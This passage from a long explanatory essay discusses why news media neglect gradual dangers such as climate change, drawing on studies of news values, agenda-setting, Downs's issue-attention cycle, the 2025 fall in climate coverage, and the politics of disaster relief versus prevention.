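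The search terms for homicide were broad too, including "assault", "shooting" and "violent crime", so they picked up many stories in which nobody died. But the count for diabetes included articles about the price of insulin. Acisu tried to exclude passing mentions by counting only articles that used the relevant words repeatedly, which cut the number of articles for many causes by half or more but didn't change the overall pattern much. Even allowing for large errors, better search terms seem unlikely to close a gap as wide as the one for heart disease.

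This comparison is better evidence that newsrooms favor novelty than that they favor sudden events. A fatal heart attack is as sudden as a murder. But nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so, as Our World in Data puts it, tomorrow's headline would be the same as today's. Climate change differs in that the situation does change, but very little from one day to the next.

### Which foreign disasters make the news

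Galtung and Ruge's critics had asked for a comparison with events that newspapers might have ignored. Fetzer and Garg (2025) made one on a large scale in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*. They measured how 466 news sources in 123 countries responded to 3,769 disasters from an international database, using about 135 million articles published since 2016. They excluded each country's coverage of its own disasters.

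For each disaster, they estimated how much more a foreign news source wrote about the affected country in the three days after it began. In simplified form, the model is:

log(1 + articles) = usual level + effect of that day + β × (disaster has just begun)

The usual level accounts for lasting differences in coverage, such as Spanish newspapers always writing a lot about Argentina. The effect of the day accounts for anything that changes coverage everywhere, such as a big election. β is roughly the remaining percentage increase in coverage after the disaster.

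| Type of disaster | Average increase in foreign coverage of the country |
|---|---|
| Earthquake | 7.4% |
| Technological accident, such as a transport crash | 2.9% |
| Wildfire | 2.1% |
| Storm | 1.3% |
| Flood, drought or extreme temperature | No robust increase |

The average increase in coverage also grew substantially once a disaster had killed more than 20 people, which looks like the threshold that Galtung and Ruge described. Coverage also depended on ties between countries. According to the model, a storm that killed 100 people in Bangladesh would get about as much extra coverage in Germany as one that killed 43 people in Italy. In Indian news sources, a storm that killed 45 people in Bangladesh would get as much as one that killed 100 in Italy.

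The result for droughts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method measures jumps in coverage. A drought has no clear first day, and if coverage built up over several months, most of it would be part of the "usual level". Fetzer and Garg got the same pattern with a window of a week on either side of the starting date, but a week is still short for a drought. The study therefore shows that droughts don't produce a burst of foreign news, but not how much foreign news they produce in total.

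The low coverage of floods is harder to explain, since they can be as sudden as wildfires. Fetzer and Garg think the press favours disasters that look dramatic. Floods may also be too common to surprise anyone, or the typical flood in the database may have killed too few people to interest foreign editors. A sudden start is evidently not enough to attract foreign coverage, and several of the disasters that climate change makes worse get little of it even when they happen on a specific date.

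### Whether journalists find newsworthiness or make it

Many media researchers reject the idea, which lists of news factors can suggest, that some events are inherently newsworthy. According to Caple and Bednarek, Joachim Staab argued in 1990 that journalists give a story its news factors by choosing which aspects to stress. In 1999, Harcup and O'Neill found one British newspaper presenting parts of the government's budget as good news while another presented the same parts as bad. They also cite Peter Vasterman, who argued that journalists produce news rather than find it. One of his examples was the wave of British press stories about a "flesh-eating virus" in 1994.

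If this is right, editors are freer to cover trends than they tend to think. One of the most tweeted British news items of 2014 was a *Telegraph* graphic showing how many Palestinian children Israeli forces had killed over a period of time. Harcup and O'Neill cite it as an example of data that can attract readers without a conventional news peg, although the war in Gaza was already in the news.

An event's characteristics partly determine how much coverage it gets. Fetzer and Garg found broadly the same preference for earthquakes over floods in many countries, which would be unlikely if each newsroom decided independently what was newsworthy. Yet the type of disaster, the number of deaths and its duration explained only about 12% of the variation in coverage, and adding the ties between countries raised this to 19%. Much of the rest may be chance, such as what else happened that day, but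 editors' own choices could also explain a large part of it.

### Owners and powerful sources

Other critics think lists of news values draw attention away from power. Stuart Hall, a British cultural theorist, argued in 1973 that news values look like neutral routines but express an ideology. Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky later argued that the American media serve the interests of powerful elites. On this view, climate change gets little coverage because thorough reporting would be inconvenient for media owners, advertisers, and the officials and companies that reporters rely on for information.

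Owners' interests sometimes show in the stories newspapers run. In 1999 the *Sun*, owned by Rupert Murdoch's company, ran stories attacking the BBC, a competitor of Murdoch's television business, and the *Daily Mail* promoted an exhibition that it sponsored. But Harcup and O'Neill identified a newspaper's own agenda in only 51 of the 711 stories from 2014. This is probably an underestimate, since a reader can't see the stories that an owner prevented.

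The causes-of-death comparison counts against a strong version of this argument, because the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News neglected the same diseases despite having different owners and different politics. Ownership may matter more for subjects in which owners or advertisers have a stake, and few of them would benefit much if strokes went unreported. All three outlets also need an audience to make money, so the comparison can't test whether that need affects what they cover.

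Newsrooms' preference for powerful sources fits more easily with the rest of the evidence. A government department or large company can hold a press conference whenever it likes and be fairly sure that reporters will come. This gives it an advantage because newsrooms need events. A hydrologist who has measured the same wells for 15 years knows more about groundwater than most ministers, but a minister can give reporters a reason to run a story by announcing a review.

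### Whether the news should mirror death rates

A newspaper that gave each cause of death space in proportion to the number of people it kills would be dull and useless, because readers already know that heart disease kills people. Murders and terrorist attacks also raise questions that a heart attack usually doesn't, such as whether the police failed or whether somebody will strike again. Our World in Data accepts much of this. It would like coverage to match deaths more closely, though not exactly, and admits that its own articles don't match them exactly either.

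One concern about news selection is that readers mistake the frequency of stories for the frequency of events. In a survey cited as evidence, 33% of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely did. The direction of cause isn't clear, since people who live in dangerous areas or already fear crime have more reason to follow crime news.

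The idea that news should report change is a good defence of ignoring a problem that stays the same. But a warming climate is changing, however gradually, so the idea is a poor defence of ignoring it. An editor can correctly say on any single day that a few hundredths of a degree isn't enough to justify a story, but the same reasoning could rule out a story every day for a century while the warming adds up.

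News coverage doesn't seem to track change very closely. Our World in Data cites a 2025 study by Calvin Isch, which found that changes in death rates explained only a tiny fraction of the changes in how much newspapers covered different causes of death. American death rates from heart disease and cancer have fallen a great deal since the 1990s, but too gradually to be news on any particular day.

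## Whether news coverage decides how much the public cares about climate change

If newsrooms pass over gradual dangers, the public may rank those dangers low. Researchers use the term "agenda-setting" for the effect of coverage on which issues people think are important. Bernard Cohen, who studied the press and foreign policy, wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". A newspaper might not persuade anyone to support a carbon tax, for example, but it could convince readers that climate change is one of the country's main problems.

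### Voters and newspapers in Chapel Hill

The best-known early test took place during the 1968 US presidential election. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw (1972) interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote. They asked each voter which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they counted political stories in the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's political news.

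Voters tended to name the issues that the media covered most. The correlation was 0.97 for major stories and 0.98 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. But there were only five main issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, welfare and civil rights), and a near-perfect correlation is much easier to get with five issues than with fifty.

McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters who leaned towards a candidate were following only the news about their own side. In 18 of 24 comparisons, these voters' priorities matched the news as a whole better than they matched the news about their preferred party.

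McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the correlations didn't prove that coverage had caused the voters' priorities. American deaths in Vietnam would have worried voters and filled newspapers in 1968 even if neither had influenced the other. Local editors may also have printed what they knew their readers cared about. But catering to local readers can't be the whole explanation, because the *New York Times*, whose editors weren't choosing stories for Chapel Hill, matched the voters' priorities about as well as the local papers did.

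### Altered newscasts

In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) tested whether coverage causes public concern by changing the news that people saw. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 to watch the previous evening's network news at Yale University on four consecutive days. The researchers had secretly inserted old stories about one national problem and cut other stories to make room.

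Participants answered questions about several problems the day before the first broadcast and the day after the last. For each problem, they said how important it was, how much they cared about it, how often they talked about it, and whether the government should do more about it even if taxes rose. The researchers added up the four answers to give each problem a score from 4 to 20.

| Problem in the added stories | Viewers | Added coverage | Rank before | Rank after |
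|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak US defences (first experiment) | 13 | 18 minutes | 6th | 2nd |
| Weak US defences (second experiment) | 15 | 17 minutes | 6th | 4th |
| Pollution | 14 | 15 minutes | 5th | 2nd |
| Inflation | 15 | 21 minutes | No effect | No effect |

In the comparison groups, the ranks of defence and pollution stayed the same. Iyengar and colleagues thought the inflation stories had no effect because participants already gave inflation an average score of 18.5 out of 20. Viewers also didn't need television to learn that prices were rising.

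The researchers randomly assigned viewing sessions to the different newscasts, so the added stories probably caused the changes. The pollution result is especially relevant to climate change, because pollution also does much of its damage gradually. But the groups were tiny, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted beyond a day. The participants were also paid to watch, whereas people at home can change the channel.

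### Articles published on random dates

Newsrooms rarely let researchers decide when they publish. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, spent nearly five years winning the cooperation of 48 American outlets, most of them small. Of these, 33 took part in the main experiments, which each worked as follows:

1. The researchers chose one of 11 policy areas, such as climate, immigration or jobs.

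2. Between two and five outlets agreed on a specific subject within that area, and each planned an article.

3. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and chose one of them at random for the outlets to publish their articles.

4. The researchers compared how many Twitter posts there were about the whole policy area in the two weeks.

Across 35 experiments, the articles raised the number of posts by an average of 19.4% on the first day. The effect disappeared by about the sixth day, after adding roughly 13,000 posts, about a tenth of a normal week's total. The increase was similar among Democrats and Republicans. Some of it came from people new to the discussion, since 23.9% more people posted about the policy area on the first day.

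Because the week was chosen at random, public interest can't have caused the articles to appear when they did. This makes the experiment the best evidence here that coverage causes attention. The articles had to suit either week, which ruled out breaking news, so journalists can evidently get people talking about a subject without a new event to report. However, people can post about immigration without ranking it above other problems. King and colleagues also chose weeks they expected to be quiet, and the articles might have had less effect in a busy one.

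A larger outlet doesn't necessarily have more influence on opinion. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments in which a major outlet had limited influence, on subjects including crime, the economy and the environment. The two projects fit Cohen's distinction fairly well, since news seems better at starting discussions than at changing opinions.

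### Downs's issue-attention cycle

An effect that fades within a week can't by itself explain why an issue stays prominent for years and then declines. Anthony Downs, the economist who had described rational ignorance, proposed an explanation in 1972. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public attention to most American domestic problems goes through five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** Conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but most people haven't noticed. Conditions are often worse at this stage than when the public finally becomes interested.

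2. **Alarmed discovery.** Dramatic events, or something else, make people suddenly aware of the problem. They are frightened but also confident that society can solve it quickly.

3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the causes. Drivers, for example, dislike smog but don't want to give up their cars.

4. **Declining interest.** Some people become discouraged, some find the subject threatening and suppress it, and others get bored. By then another problem has usually reached the second stage.

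5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. But the agencies and programmes that governments created at its height usually survive, and it still gets more attention on average than it did before its discovery.

Downs thought a problem was likely to follow this pattern if it hurt a minority much more than everyone else, arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful group, and was no longer exciting in itself. Climate change easily meets the second condition, because most people use fossil fuels. As heatwaves and fires affect more people, it meets the other two less clearly. Inflation fails the first condition, since almost everybody pays higher prices, which may be why the public rarely forgets about it for long.

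### Climate coverage since 2004

The Media and Climate Change Observatory at the University of Colorado Boulder counts how often the terms "climate change" and "global warming" appear in 131 newspapers, radio stations and television channels in 59 countries. According to its report *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025), coverage since 2004 was highest in 2021, followed by 2022, 2023, 2019 and 2007.

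The geographer Mike Hulme described these ups and downs as a series of issue-attention cycles. Hulme (2022), in *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?*, connected each one with events at the time:

| Period of high coverage | Events that Hulme connected with it |
|---|---|
| 1989–91 | The end of the Cold War and the arrival of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body |
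| 2006–09 | The approach of the Copenhagen climate summit |
| 2015–16 | The Paris summit and agreement |
| 2019–21 | New protest movements, a new round of IPCC reports and the Glasgow summit |

Most of these were diplomatic or scientific events that officials had scheduled, rather than the kind of shock Downs had in mind. Regional figures also suggest that summits matter. Mooney (2025), in *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*, noted that coverage in Africa and in Central and South America peaked in 2022 rather than 2021, during the summit in Egypt.

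Downs's cycle fits the later part of the record better than the whole of it. Coverage in 2025 was 38% lower than in 2021, yet 2025 still ranked tenth of the 22 years since 2004. As Downs predicted, the issue kept more attention than it had before it became prominent. But climate change has returned to prominence several times and peaked more than 30 years after the first of Hulme's cycles, which is more than an occasional revival. The counts also can't show whether attention fell because people had realised how much a solution would cost.

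### The fall in 2025

Worldwide news coverage of climate change fell by 14% in 2025, even though it was the third-warmest year on record. Fires destroyed neighbourhoods in Los Angeles that year, a heatwave killed more than 24,000 people in Europe, and catastrophic floods hit Southeast Asia.

Disasters did produce some coverage. Newspapers around the world ran 27% more climate stories in January 2025 than in December 2024, and coverage on US television rose by 168%. The Los Angeles fires weren't the only cause, since Donald Trump also returned to the presidency that month and the United States announced that it would leave the Paris agreement. By November, even the annual climate summit, held in Brazil, produced no increase in US newspaper coverage. The five leading papers published 362 articles that month, fewer than in any earlier month of 2025 except May.

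Article counts can exaggerate a decline in coverage. Mike Schäfer, a communication researcher at the University of Zurich, told Mooney that the counts don't adjust for newspapers publishing fewer articles overall. Other researchers pointed out that journalists may now write about "net zero" or "clean energy" without using the observatory's two search terms. Coverage was also unusually high in 2021, where the comparison starts, partly because the pandemic had pushed the Glasgow summit back to that year.

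Shrinking newspapers can't account for the American decline, because climate coverage has also fallen as a share of all news. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026) reports that, in a count by the media watchdog FAIR, 2.4% of items from 248 US online outlets contained "climate change" in 2021 and 1.3% did in 2025. Journalists hadn't switched to stronger language either, since the share of items containing "climate crisis" fell from 0.4% in 2021 to 0.1% in early 2026. They could still have moved to other terms, such as "net zero".

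### Why editors ran fewer climate stories

The SPIKE Center for Sustainability Education's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026) reports several explanations for the fall from Max Boykoff, who leads the observatory. Newsrooms had merged and cut staff, and the Trump administration was generating a lot of other news. Editors may also have sensed that readers were tired of the subject, and reporters may have been reluctant to link disasters to climate science, which had become politically contested.

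The best-known cuts to climate teams came too late to explain much of the fall in 2025. Nieman Reports' *What Is Happening to Climate Journalism?* (2026) reports that CBS News cut most of its climate team in late 2025 and its last climate reporter in April 2026. The *Washington Post* laid off 14 climate journalists, 74% of its climate desk, in February 2026. In May, NPR, the US public radio network, cut two people from its climate team and moved the other eight to its national desk.

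These cuts could keep coverage low even if the politics change. Nieman Reports cites research showing that outlets with climate or environment reporters are much more likely to connect extreme heat with climate change. But outlets that care about the climate are also more likely to employ such reporters, so the reporters may not be the only reason for the difference.

In the United States, politics explains the timing of the drop in climate coverage better than reader boredom does. In FAIR's data, climate items averaged 2.2% of the news from January 2021 to November 2024 and 1.2% from December 2024, just after Trump's election, to March 2026. Boredom would probably have caused a more gradual decline.

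Yet competition for space doesn't seem to fully explain the drop. If new stories had displaced every other subject equally, they would have had to take up about 45% of all news to reduce climate change's share from 2.2% to 1.2%. Even in March 2026, when the United States was at war with Iran, only 10.5% of news items contained both "Iran" and "war". Something must have reduced climate coverage more than coverage of the average subject. Reporters who would otherwise have covered climate change may have been busy with the new administration, or politicians may have made fewer climate announcements for them to report.

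American politics also does little to explain the decline in coverage elsewhere. In the UK, coverage had fallen to around its pandemic level by the summer of 2025. James Painter of the Reuters Institute told Mooney that little newsworthy was happening and that the British government was avoiding a contested subject. Rogelio Fernández Reyes, of the observatory's team, thought that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the rise of right-wing parties had pushed climate change down the agenda across Europe.

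Editors could also be wrong about what their readers want. Prospect's *The impact of the climate crisis is now obvious, and terrifying* (2026) argues that detailed readership figures have made editors less willing to publish stories simply because they think people should read them. Most news organisations ignored a 2026 study suggesting that a major Atlantic current was much more likely to collapse than scientists had thought. The *Guardian* covered it, but the story wasn't among the site's ten most read on the day Prospect's columnist checked. A survey of audiences in eight countries suggests more interest, and the University of Oxford headlined its summary *Climate interest stays high as news coverage fades* (2025). People may say they are interested in climate news and still click on something else, so editors and pollsters could both be partly right.

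### Whether concern followed coverage

In the 2000s, Americans' concern about global warming rose and fell with news coverage. The share who told Gallup they worried a great deal about it rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% in 2010. In a 2012 interview with the television programme *Frontline*, the sociologist Robert Brulle said that coverage had peaked in 2007 and 2008 and then returned to about its 2002 level.

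Concern has followed coverage much less closely in the 2020s. Americans' worry was almost the same in 2026 as in 2020, although coverage rose to a record and then fell steeply between those years. Two polls six years apart could miss a temporary rise, but annual surveys in other countries also suggest that opinion has been stable.

Reuters Institute's *Climate Change news audience report 2025* describes "climate perception inertia", meaning that people's views, attitudes and engagement with climate information have barely changed. For the report, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed more than 8,000 people online in Brazil, France, Germany, India, Japan, Pakistan, the UK and the US in September and October 2025. According to Creatives Unite's *Climate news engagement falling across Europe as trust gaps widen*, 47% of respondents had come across climate news in the previous week, compared with the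 University of Oxford's figure of 50% for 2024. Use of climate news was declining in five of the eight countries, including the US and the UK.

As during the pandemic, attention appears to have fallen without concern falling much. Agenda-setting is about how people rank issues rather than how much each one worries them, so this isn't necessarily evidence against it. Climate change moved down Europeans' list of priorities between 2020 and 2024, but war and inflation would probably have pushed it down even if newspapers had kept writing about it.

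The decades may differ because more people had made up their minds by the 2020s, so news had less effect on them. Coverage may also never have been the main cause of concern, and both coverage and concern may have been responding to politicians and the economy.

### Politicians, the economy and the weather

Brulle had tested this second possibility with Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins. Brulle and colleagues combined the results of 74 surveys into an index of American concern for each quarter from 2002 to 2010, then estimated how closely it followed several influences. In simplified form:

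concern = b₁ × politicians' signals + b₂ × economy + b₃ × coverage + b₄ × weather + b₅ × scientific information + b₆ × campaigning

Each b measures how much concern changes when that influence changes and the others stay the same. Politicians' signals and the economy had the largest effects. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress made statements about the climate and fell when Republicans voted against environmental measures, which they did more often from 2008 to 2010. Concern also rose with news coverage, but the effect faded quickly. Scientific information had little effect, and extreme weather had none.

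The result for weather applies to the country as a whole, so a flood in Iowa could change the minds of people who lost their homes without moving the national average. *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* (Carmichael and Brulle, 2017) extended the analysis to cover 2001 to 2013 and found that weather did influence concern. Politicians, campaigning and the economy still mattered, while scientific information had no effect.

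Both studies concluded that coverage has an important influence on concern, but that politicians' signals and the economy largely drive the coverage. Coverage still matters, because few voters hear a speech in Congress except through the news. If a series of speeches led newspapers to publish 50 extra articles, and every 10 articles raised concern by 0.2 points, the speeches would raise concern by one point through the news. Politicians would be the original cause of that increase, but it would not happen if newspapers ignored the speeches.

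The statistical evidence is also fragile. Nine years contain only 36 quarters, and unemployment, Republican opposition and declining coverage overlapped after 2008, so their effects are hard to separate. When Brulle and colleagues added the previous quarter's concern to the model, none of the influences remained statistically significant. They left it out of their main results, citing research that including it can hide real effects when the influences follow trends. They may have been right, but their ranking of causes depends on a disputed choice of method.

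Still, other evidence also suggests that politicians matter. Mildenberger and Leiserowitz reached a similar conclusion, and US coverage fell sharply when a president hostile to climate policy was elected. Public concern did not fall with coverage this time, perhaps because Democrats and Republicans already held firmly opposing views.

### When editors follow the public

Coverage can also result from public priorities. In *Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News*, Wlezien and Soroka (2024) studied news coverage, government budgets and public preferences on defence, welfare and health care in the United States. They found that the media largely reflected the public and policy rather than leading them. They didn't study climate change, and people have more direct experience of health care than of global temperature, so the news may influence opinion more on climate than on health care.

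Knowing whether news coverage or public concern changed first doesn't settle which one caused the other to change. Suppose readers begin to lose interest in climate change in January. Editors see fewer clicks in February and cut coverage, and a March poll finds that climate change has dropped down the public's list of priorities. Someone who compared only the coverage and the poll would see coverage fall first and might wrongly conclude that the editors' cuts caused the loss of interest.

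The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decided what appeared and when. They show that news can make people discuss an issue and, at least briefly, give it higher priority. But the New Haven experiment used far more coverage than climate change gets. Its 15 minutes of coverage made up 12.5% of four half-hour newscasts. In FAIR's data, climate change peaked at 3.4% of US online news in October 2021, including articles that only mentioned it. Nieman Reports cites an estimate that climate journalism has made up about 0.55% of reporting by leading US news organisations, with only minor changes over 40 years.

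The recent decline in coverage therefore probably explains only a small part of climate change's low priority. Only 1% of respondents put the issue first in the experiment Yeager and colleagues published in 2011, and the share was the same in the November 2025 poll. The questions differed, but the results show no sign that record coverage between them had a lasting effect on how Americans ranked the issue.

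Constantly scarce coverage could affect public concern more than the ups and downs in coverage do, by keeping climate change behind problems that people hear about every day. Nobody can measure that effect from the historical record, because no country in these studies has had years of climate coverage on the scale of the New Haven newscasts.

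## Why governments respond to disasters more than to warnings

Governments often spend far more after a disaster than before one. Between 1985 and 2004, the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief after natural disasters and $195 million a year on preparing for them, in 2008 prices. Yet a government can act before voters put a danger first. It employs hydrologists, epidemiologists and engineers who watch trends that newspapers don't cover, and it can build a flood wall that hardly anyone has asked for.

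### What a politician gains from a flood wall

Suppose a mayor has $10 million and an ageing levee. Repairing it would close a road for a year, and a flood may never come while she is in office. If one does come and the levee holds, residents won't see the damage the repair prevented. If she leaves the levee alone and it fails, she can visit shelters and announce payments, and the families who receive them will credit her. She might sincerely want to keep people safe and still see that repairing the levee would do less for her career than responding to a flood.

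Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, who compiled the spending figures above, tested whether voters create these incentives. They compared presidential election results in about 3,100 US counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending there in the three years before each election. In simplified form, they estimated:

vote share of the president's party = b₁ × relief + b₂ × preparedness + b₃ × damage + b₄ × previous vote share

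The analysis adjusted for lasting differences between counties and for anything that affected the whole country in a given year. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in the county. On average, the party gained one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Voters were ignoring something that seems to have been excellent value. Healy and Malhotra estimated the return on preparedness in three steps:

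1. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. That 1% cost $6.7 million and prevented $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar.

2. A flood wall keeps working, so the saving recurs in later four-year cycles. They reduced future savings by 4% a year for interest and 6% a year for wear.

3. Adding up all the future cycles gives $7.37 ÷ (1.04⁴ × 1.06⁴ − 1), or about $15.

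Sampling error in the first step alone means the true figure behind the $15 estimate could plausibly be anywhere from about $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average, and the next project would probably save less if governments had already done the most urgent ones. But even $3 would be a good return. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) cites an estimate of $13 from the US Chamber of Commerce, which is similar to the $15.

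The results count against impatience as an explanation for how voters behaved. Relief had a similar effect whether Healy and Malhotra counted only the year before an election or all three years. Voters also failed to reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so they weren't just crediting the wrong president. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but not when it paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending pays for shared benefits, and the 0.4% that went to individuals is too little to tell whether voters would have rewarded it.

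### Whether voters want prevention

Malhotra later used these findings in Good Authority to explain why the United States was so poorly equipped for a pandemic. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) think the findings are weak evidence of what voters want, because election results show only what voters rewarded. They surveyed 2,932 US adults in 2021 and found that 69% would put disaster prevention ahead of relief, and 20% would put relief first. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

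Respondents then rated hypothetical governors, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters. Spending more on prevention raised a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

The survey's wording probably raised support for prevention. It described prevention as money the government spends "ahead to prevent a future disaster", which assumes that a disaster is coming and that the money will stop it. The mayor can't be sure of either when she considers her levee. However, 30% of respondents had mentioned prevention in their own words before the survey brought it up, almost as many as mentioned relief (33%). Gilens and colleagues also found 11 referendums on disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put to voters since 1990. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all referendums put to them by state legislatures, though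 some of the votes on preparedness came soon after a disaster.

Both studies could be right if voters support prevention but rarely hear about it. The survey respondents knew what each governor had done, whereas real voters may never learn that their county replaced its storm drains.

Voters may also distrust what they do hear. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a mathematical model in which voters don't know politicians' motives. For example, voters can't easily tell whether a levee contract is meant to protect the town or enrich the mayor's friends. In the model, even fully rational voters keep re-electing politicians they know spend too little on prevention. But Gilens and colleagues found that their respondents didn't consider the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief to prevention.

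Project Impact, a federal programme in the late 1990s, suggests that visible prevention can win votes. It gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the vote share in participating counties shifted 1.9% more towards the Democrats than it did elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area. Observers credited the programme with limiting the damage there.

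### Short terms, unclear responsibility and organised opposition

Officials can have reasons to delay even if voters are patient. Olson and Rejeski (2018), in *Slow Threats and Environmental Policy*, note that US political appointees stay two years on average, while soil erosion and species loss take decades. An appointee who starts a programme against erosion must fund it from this year's budget and will leave long before anyone can measure its effect on the soil.

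It may also be unclear whose job a slow-building risk is. Boin and Lodge (2019), in *The Twilight Zone between crisis and risk management*, describe two kinds of government office. Risk managers handle dangers that they can define and assign a probability, such as a fire in a public building. Crisis managers handle emergencies that have already begun. Bacteria that gradually become resistant to antibiotics can be left to neither, because the danger is too uncertain for the risk managers and not yet urgent enough for the crisis managers. Boin and Lodge propose a separate organisation to watch such threats. Their account is plausible, but it rests on examples, and they don't measure how often a threat goes unmanaged for this reason.

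Prevention also tends to impose costs now on organised groups, while the benefits come later to people who aren't organised, many of whom may not have been born yet. Suppose a pollution rule would cost ten companies $100 million each and give 340 million people benefits worth $2 billion in total. The benefits would be twice the total cost, but they would come to only about $6 per person. The companies will hire lobbyists to oppose the rule, while hardly any citizens will write to their representatives to support it.

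Gilens and colleagues suggest that disaster relief has a political advantage over prevention because its benefits go to a small group of people who can demand them loudly, whereas prevention may have broad support that lawmakers barely hear. Their survey didn't test this idea, which they offer as a subject for future research.

### Two storms in India

If governments neglect problems partly because nobody hears about them, news coverage should affect what governments do. This is hard to show because the worst disasters attract both reporters and aid. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) addressed this difficulty by looking at what else was in the news when each disaster struck.

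In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a student near Atlanta shot and wounded six classmates, a month after the massacre at Columbine High School. US television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the US government gave the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, a similar storm had hit India when there was less competing news. The networks covered that one, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid.

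Two storms could be a coincidence, so Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries from 1968 to 2002. They needed something that changed a disaster's chance of making the news but had nothing to do with how bad it was. Economists call this an instrument. They used two:

- **The Olympics.** The Games fill the news on dates that organisers set years in advance.
- **News pressure.** This is the number of minutes that evening broadcasts gave to their top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. On the day a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson, the top three took up 16.5 minutes of a half-hour programme.

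The networks covered about 10% of the disasters, and the United States sent relief to 19%. Competing news lowered both chances:

| Competing news | Change in chance of coverage | Change in chance of US relief |
|---|---|---|
| The disaster happened during the Olympics | −5 points | −6 points |
| The top three stories took 2.4 minutes longer | −4 points | −3 points |

A disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of receiving relief.

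If competing news affects relief only by pushing the disaster off television, dividing one effect by the other gives the effect of coverage itself:

effect of coverage on relief = effect of competing news on relief ÷ effect of competing news on coverage

Each extra minute of news pressure reduced the chance of relief by about 1.2 percentage points and the chance of coverage by about 1.6. Dividing the first effect by the second, before rounding, gives an estimate that coverage raised the chance of relief by 74 points. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated 68 points, with a standard error of 25, when they used both news pressure and the Olympics as instruments and adjusted for the disaster's severity. The estimates are rough, and the one based on the Olympics alone was 110 points, more than a probability can rise.

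The large effect applies only to borderline disasters, which make the news on a quiet day but not on a busy one. A catastrophe like the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would have received aid without news coverage, and many small landslides would get none regardless. Averaged over all disasters, coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points.

Big news might also distract officials directly, which would make television coverage seem more influential than it was. To check this, Eisensee and Strömberg left out the most political Olympics, including Moscow in 1980, and found that the negative effect on relief was just as strong. They also dropped the third of each year's disasters that faced the most competing news, reasoning that a slow news week wouldn't by itself make an ambassador more generous. The estimates were similar but much less precise. The evidence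 that coverage influenced relief is good, but it doesn't show whether officials were answering public pressure, seeking publicity or treating coverage as a sign of what Americans cared about.

### Volcanoes, droughts and famines

Television favoured some kinds of disaster heavily:

| Disaster | Share covered | Share given US relief | Deaths needed to match the coverage of one volcano death |
|---|---|---|---|
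| Volcano | 30% | 27% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 21% | 2 |
| Storm | 14% | 17% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 22% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 12% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 30% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 13% | 38,920 |

Eisensee and Strömberg write in their introduction that 40,000 people must die in a drought for every person killed by a volcano to give the two disasters the same chance of coverage. Their detailed results give roughly that figure for food shortages, and a much lower one for droughts. Even the figure for food shortages is uncertain, because it rests on only 38 cases and the model works in multiples of deaths, which magnifies small errors. If food shortages were more newsworthy by one standard error, the ratio would fall from about 39,000 to about 7,500. The ranking of disaster types by newsworthiness is more reliable than the ratios, and slow disasters rank lowest.

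Droughts received relief more often than earthquakes despite getting far less news coverage. The droughts killed an average of more than 18,000 people each, so officials may have noticed these slow disasters without television reports.

Disaster declarations were also cheap. An ambassador could at first release only $25,000, though more money often followed. News coverage can probably sway a decision like that much more easily than it can help pass a climate law that has organised opponents. Sending aid after a storm does not prepare people for the next one.

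### When a disaster changes policy

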